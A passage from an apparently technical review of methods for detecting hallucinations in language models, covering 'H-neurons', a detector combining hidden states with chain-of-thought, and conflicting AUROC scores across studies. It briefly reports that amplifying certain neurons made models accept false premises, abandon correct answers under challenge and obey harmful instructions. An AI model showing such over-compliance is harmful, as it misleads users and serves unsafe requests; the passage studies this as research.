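These interventions show that the features influence whether a model answers, but not that they record whether the answer is true. When a model wrongly gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, the name is familiar, so a feature for unknown names should not activate. This kind of feature should therefore help mainly with the errors that Cheang and colleagues call unassociated, which ordinary probes already detect fairly well. Compared with those probes, it would make the reason for flagging an answer clearer but would not detect more errors.

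### Neurons that predict hallucination

Other researchers have looked for the signal in single neurons, the small units inside each layer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while a model answered trivia questions. They then trained a linear classifier with a penalty on the total size of its weights $w_j$:

$$\min_w\ \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

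This L1 penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand had a nonzero weight, and those with positive weights were called "H-neurons".

On TriviaQA, a classifier based on these neurons was right 84 percent of the time for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 65 percent for one based on the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, it was right 96 percent of the time. The paper describes the advantage over random neurons as consistent across all models and tests, but for Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, the classifier was right only 43 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for random neurons.

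Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activity by a factor between 0 and 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. In some tests, though, compliance dipped at intermediate factors. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy requests even when the result is false or unsafe. The intervention therefore led to a different interpretation of the neurons from the one the correlation had suggested.

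A follow-up, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026), repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with more mixed results. It used only questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, which probably makes detection easier. Nine neurons were enough for an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA with Gemma, and eight for 0.97 on biomedical questions. On Natural Questions, four neurons reached only 0.63.

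They also switched the neurons off and counted correct answers:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-neurons off | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy slightly, although it might be expected to raise accuracy if they caused false answers. Accuracy possibly fell because a less compliant model declines more questions, and the labelling procedure counted refusals as incorrect. Cavus and colleagues interpret the drop as confirming a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce. On TriviaQA, however, switching off random neurons produced a drop more than half as large, and the significance test compared the altered model with the unaltered one, not with the random control.

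If two neurons always become active together, the method's L1 penalty can keep either one and discard the other. Of the 22 neurons the method selected for Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it had left out. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled TriviaQA data, the Jaccard similarity between the resulting sets averaged 0.47, roughly that of two sets of ten neurons that share six. With a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the neurons selected with the L1 penalty were among the top-ranked.

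A short list of neurons can therefore predict hallucinations even if hallucinations don't arise specifically in those neurons. Users also learn little from reading the list. For example, the neuron that reappeared most often across datasets and models was number 4146 in layer 16, but that number is meaningless without further study of what activates the neuron.

### Joining hidden states to written reasoning

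Written reasoning has the opposite problem, since people can read it but can't tell how much it contributed to the verdict. Song and colleagues combine it with hidden states in a trained detector:

1. The model answers the question directly.
2. It answers again with a chain of thought.
3. It receives its direct answer alone and writes a question that would lead to it. If this differs a lot from the real question, the answer may not fit.
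4. A program splits the chain of thought into short segments at words such as "therefore" and "because". The language model turns each segment into a list of numbers, and another network compresses these into a single list, $h_{\text{CoT}}$.
5. A further network reads the internal representations of the original question, the direct answer and the reconstructed question. It computes a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reasoning by it, giving $g \cdot h_{\text{CoT}}$.
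6. An attention layer combines the internal representations with the gated reasoning, and a classifier gives the verdict.

The gate lets the detector ignore reasoning that looks unhelpful. At 0.1, for instance, only a tenth of the reasoning signal remains.

They compared this with several detectors, including V-STaR, which checks written reasoning, and HaloScope, which reads hidden states. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

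| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.597 | 0.624 | 0.597 |
| V-STaR (written reasoning) | 0.639 | 0.711 | 0.766 |
| HaloScope (hidden states) | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.704 |
| Combination | 0.840 | 0.857 | 0.792 |

V-STaR did better on mathematics and HaloScope on factual questions, and the combination beat both on all three datasets. The same held for Llama-2-7B-chat, though the combination's lead on TriviaQA was only 2 points, about the same as the reported variation in each score. The results don't show that hidden states generally work for facts and fail for mathematics, because SAPLMA also reads hidden states and did equally badly on TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

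Removing the hidden states, the reasoning or the reconstructed question made the combined detector worse, so each seems to help. The comparison with HaloScope is uneven, however, because HaloScope learns from unlabelled answers, while the combined detector learned from labels produced by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with experts deciding the cases where the two models' labels differed.

Song and colleagues also claim that the detector is interpretable, based on a map of its attention. In the published example, the model answered that everyone in Ireland speaks Irish. The map links this answer to phrases in the chain of thought about Ireland having two official languages and English being widely spoken. They take this as confirmation that the verdict rests on an identifiable contradiction.

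The published equations don't support that interpretation. By the time the reasoning reaches the attention layer, it is one list of numbers, with no separate phrases left to attend to. Attention weights always add up to 1, so with a single item of score $s$ the weight is

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s} = 1,$$

whatever the answer and the reasoning contain. The map must come from a different calculation or from a version of the detector that the equations don't describe. There is a further consequence. If the equations are complete, the hidden states can affect the layer's output only through the gate, so the detector couldn't compare them with the reasoning in any detail. A connection that carries the hidden states around the attention layer would avoid this, and such connections are common, but the equations don't include one.

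Even a correct attention map wouldn't be enough to explain the verdict. The paper on structured knowledge described above also uses attention, but acknowledges that attention weights are not faithful explanations of a model's decisions. Corrupting the phrase about two official languages, as in the test by Lanham and colleagues, would provide better evidence. If the verdict changed, the user would have a readable contradiction and a sign that the detector had used it.

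### Conflicting scores for the same detectors

SAPLMA's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.62 across both models and all three datasets in this study, but reached about 0.91 on HaluBench in PARALLAX, the comparison of 22 detectors described earlier. HaloScope performed well in this study but near chance in PARALLAX.

The language model's size is unlikely to be the main reason, because SAPLMA also did well on HaluBench with smaller models. The dataset matters more. SAPLMA scored close to chance on HaluEval and RAGTruth in PARALLAX itself, so its low scores here are not unusual.

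The way the two detectors learn may explain why their scores moved in opposite directions. SAPLMA learns from labels, so it can use any stylistic clues that HaluBench inherited from the older datasets it combines. According to *HARP*, HaloScope uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in the hidden states of unlabelled answers, then trains a probe on the result. In a collection as mixed as HaluBench, those directions may reflect the subject or source of a question more than whether the answer is true. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, one model answered questions from one dataset at a time, which removes much of that variation. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody appears to have tested it.

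SAPLMA did much worse than HaloScope here, even though it trains on labels, which should normally be an advantage. The gap is unexplained, but SAPLMA's training may have been at fault. Song and colleagues don't say which examples or which layer they used for it, and a probe trained on too few answers, or on simple true and false statements, could easily do badly on a model's own answers.

HaloScope's scores also differ between studies that used the same datasets and closely related versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

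| Detector and dataset | AUROC in Song and colleagues | AUROC in *HARP* |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope, TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| HaloScope, TriviaQA | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy, TruthfulQA | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The studies sampled answers at different levels of randomness and labelled them differently, with *HARP* using similarity to a reference answer rather than the verdicts of language models. These differences should also affect semantic entropy, but its TruthfulQA scores differ by only 5 points between studies, compared with 16 for HaloScope. Much of HaloScope's gap therefore probably comes from how each team set it up, such as which layer the team used or how many directions it kept.
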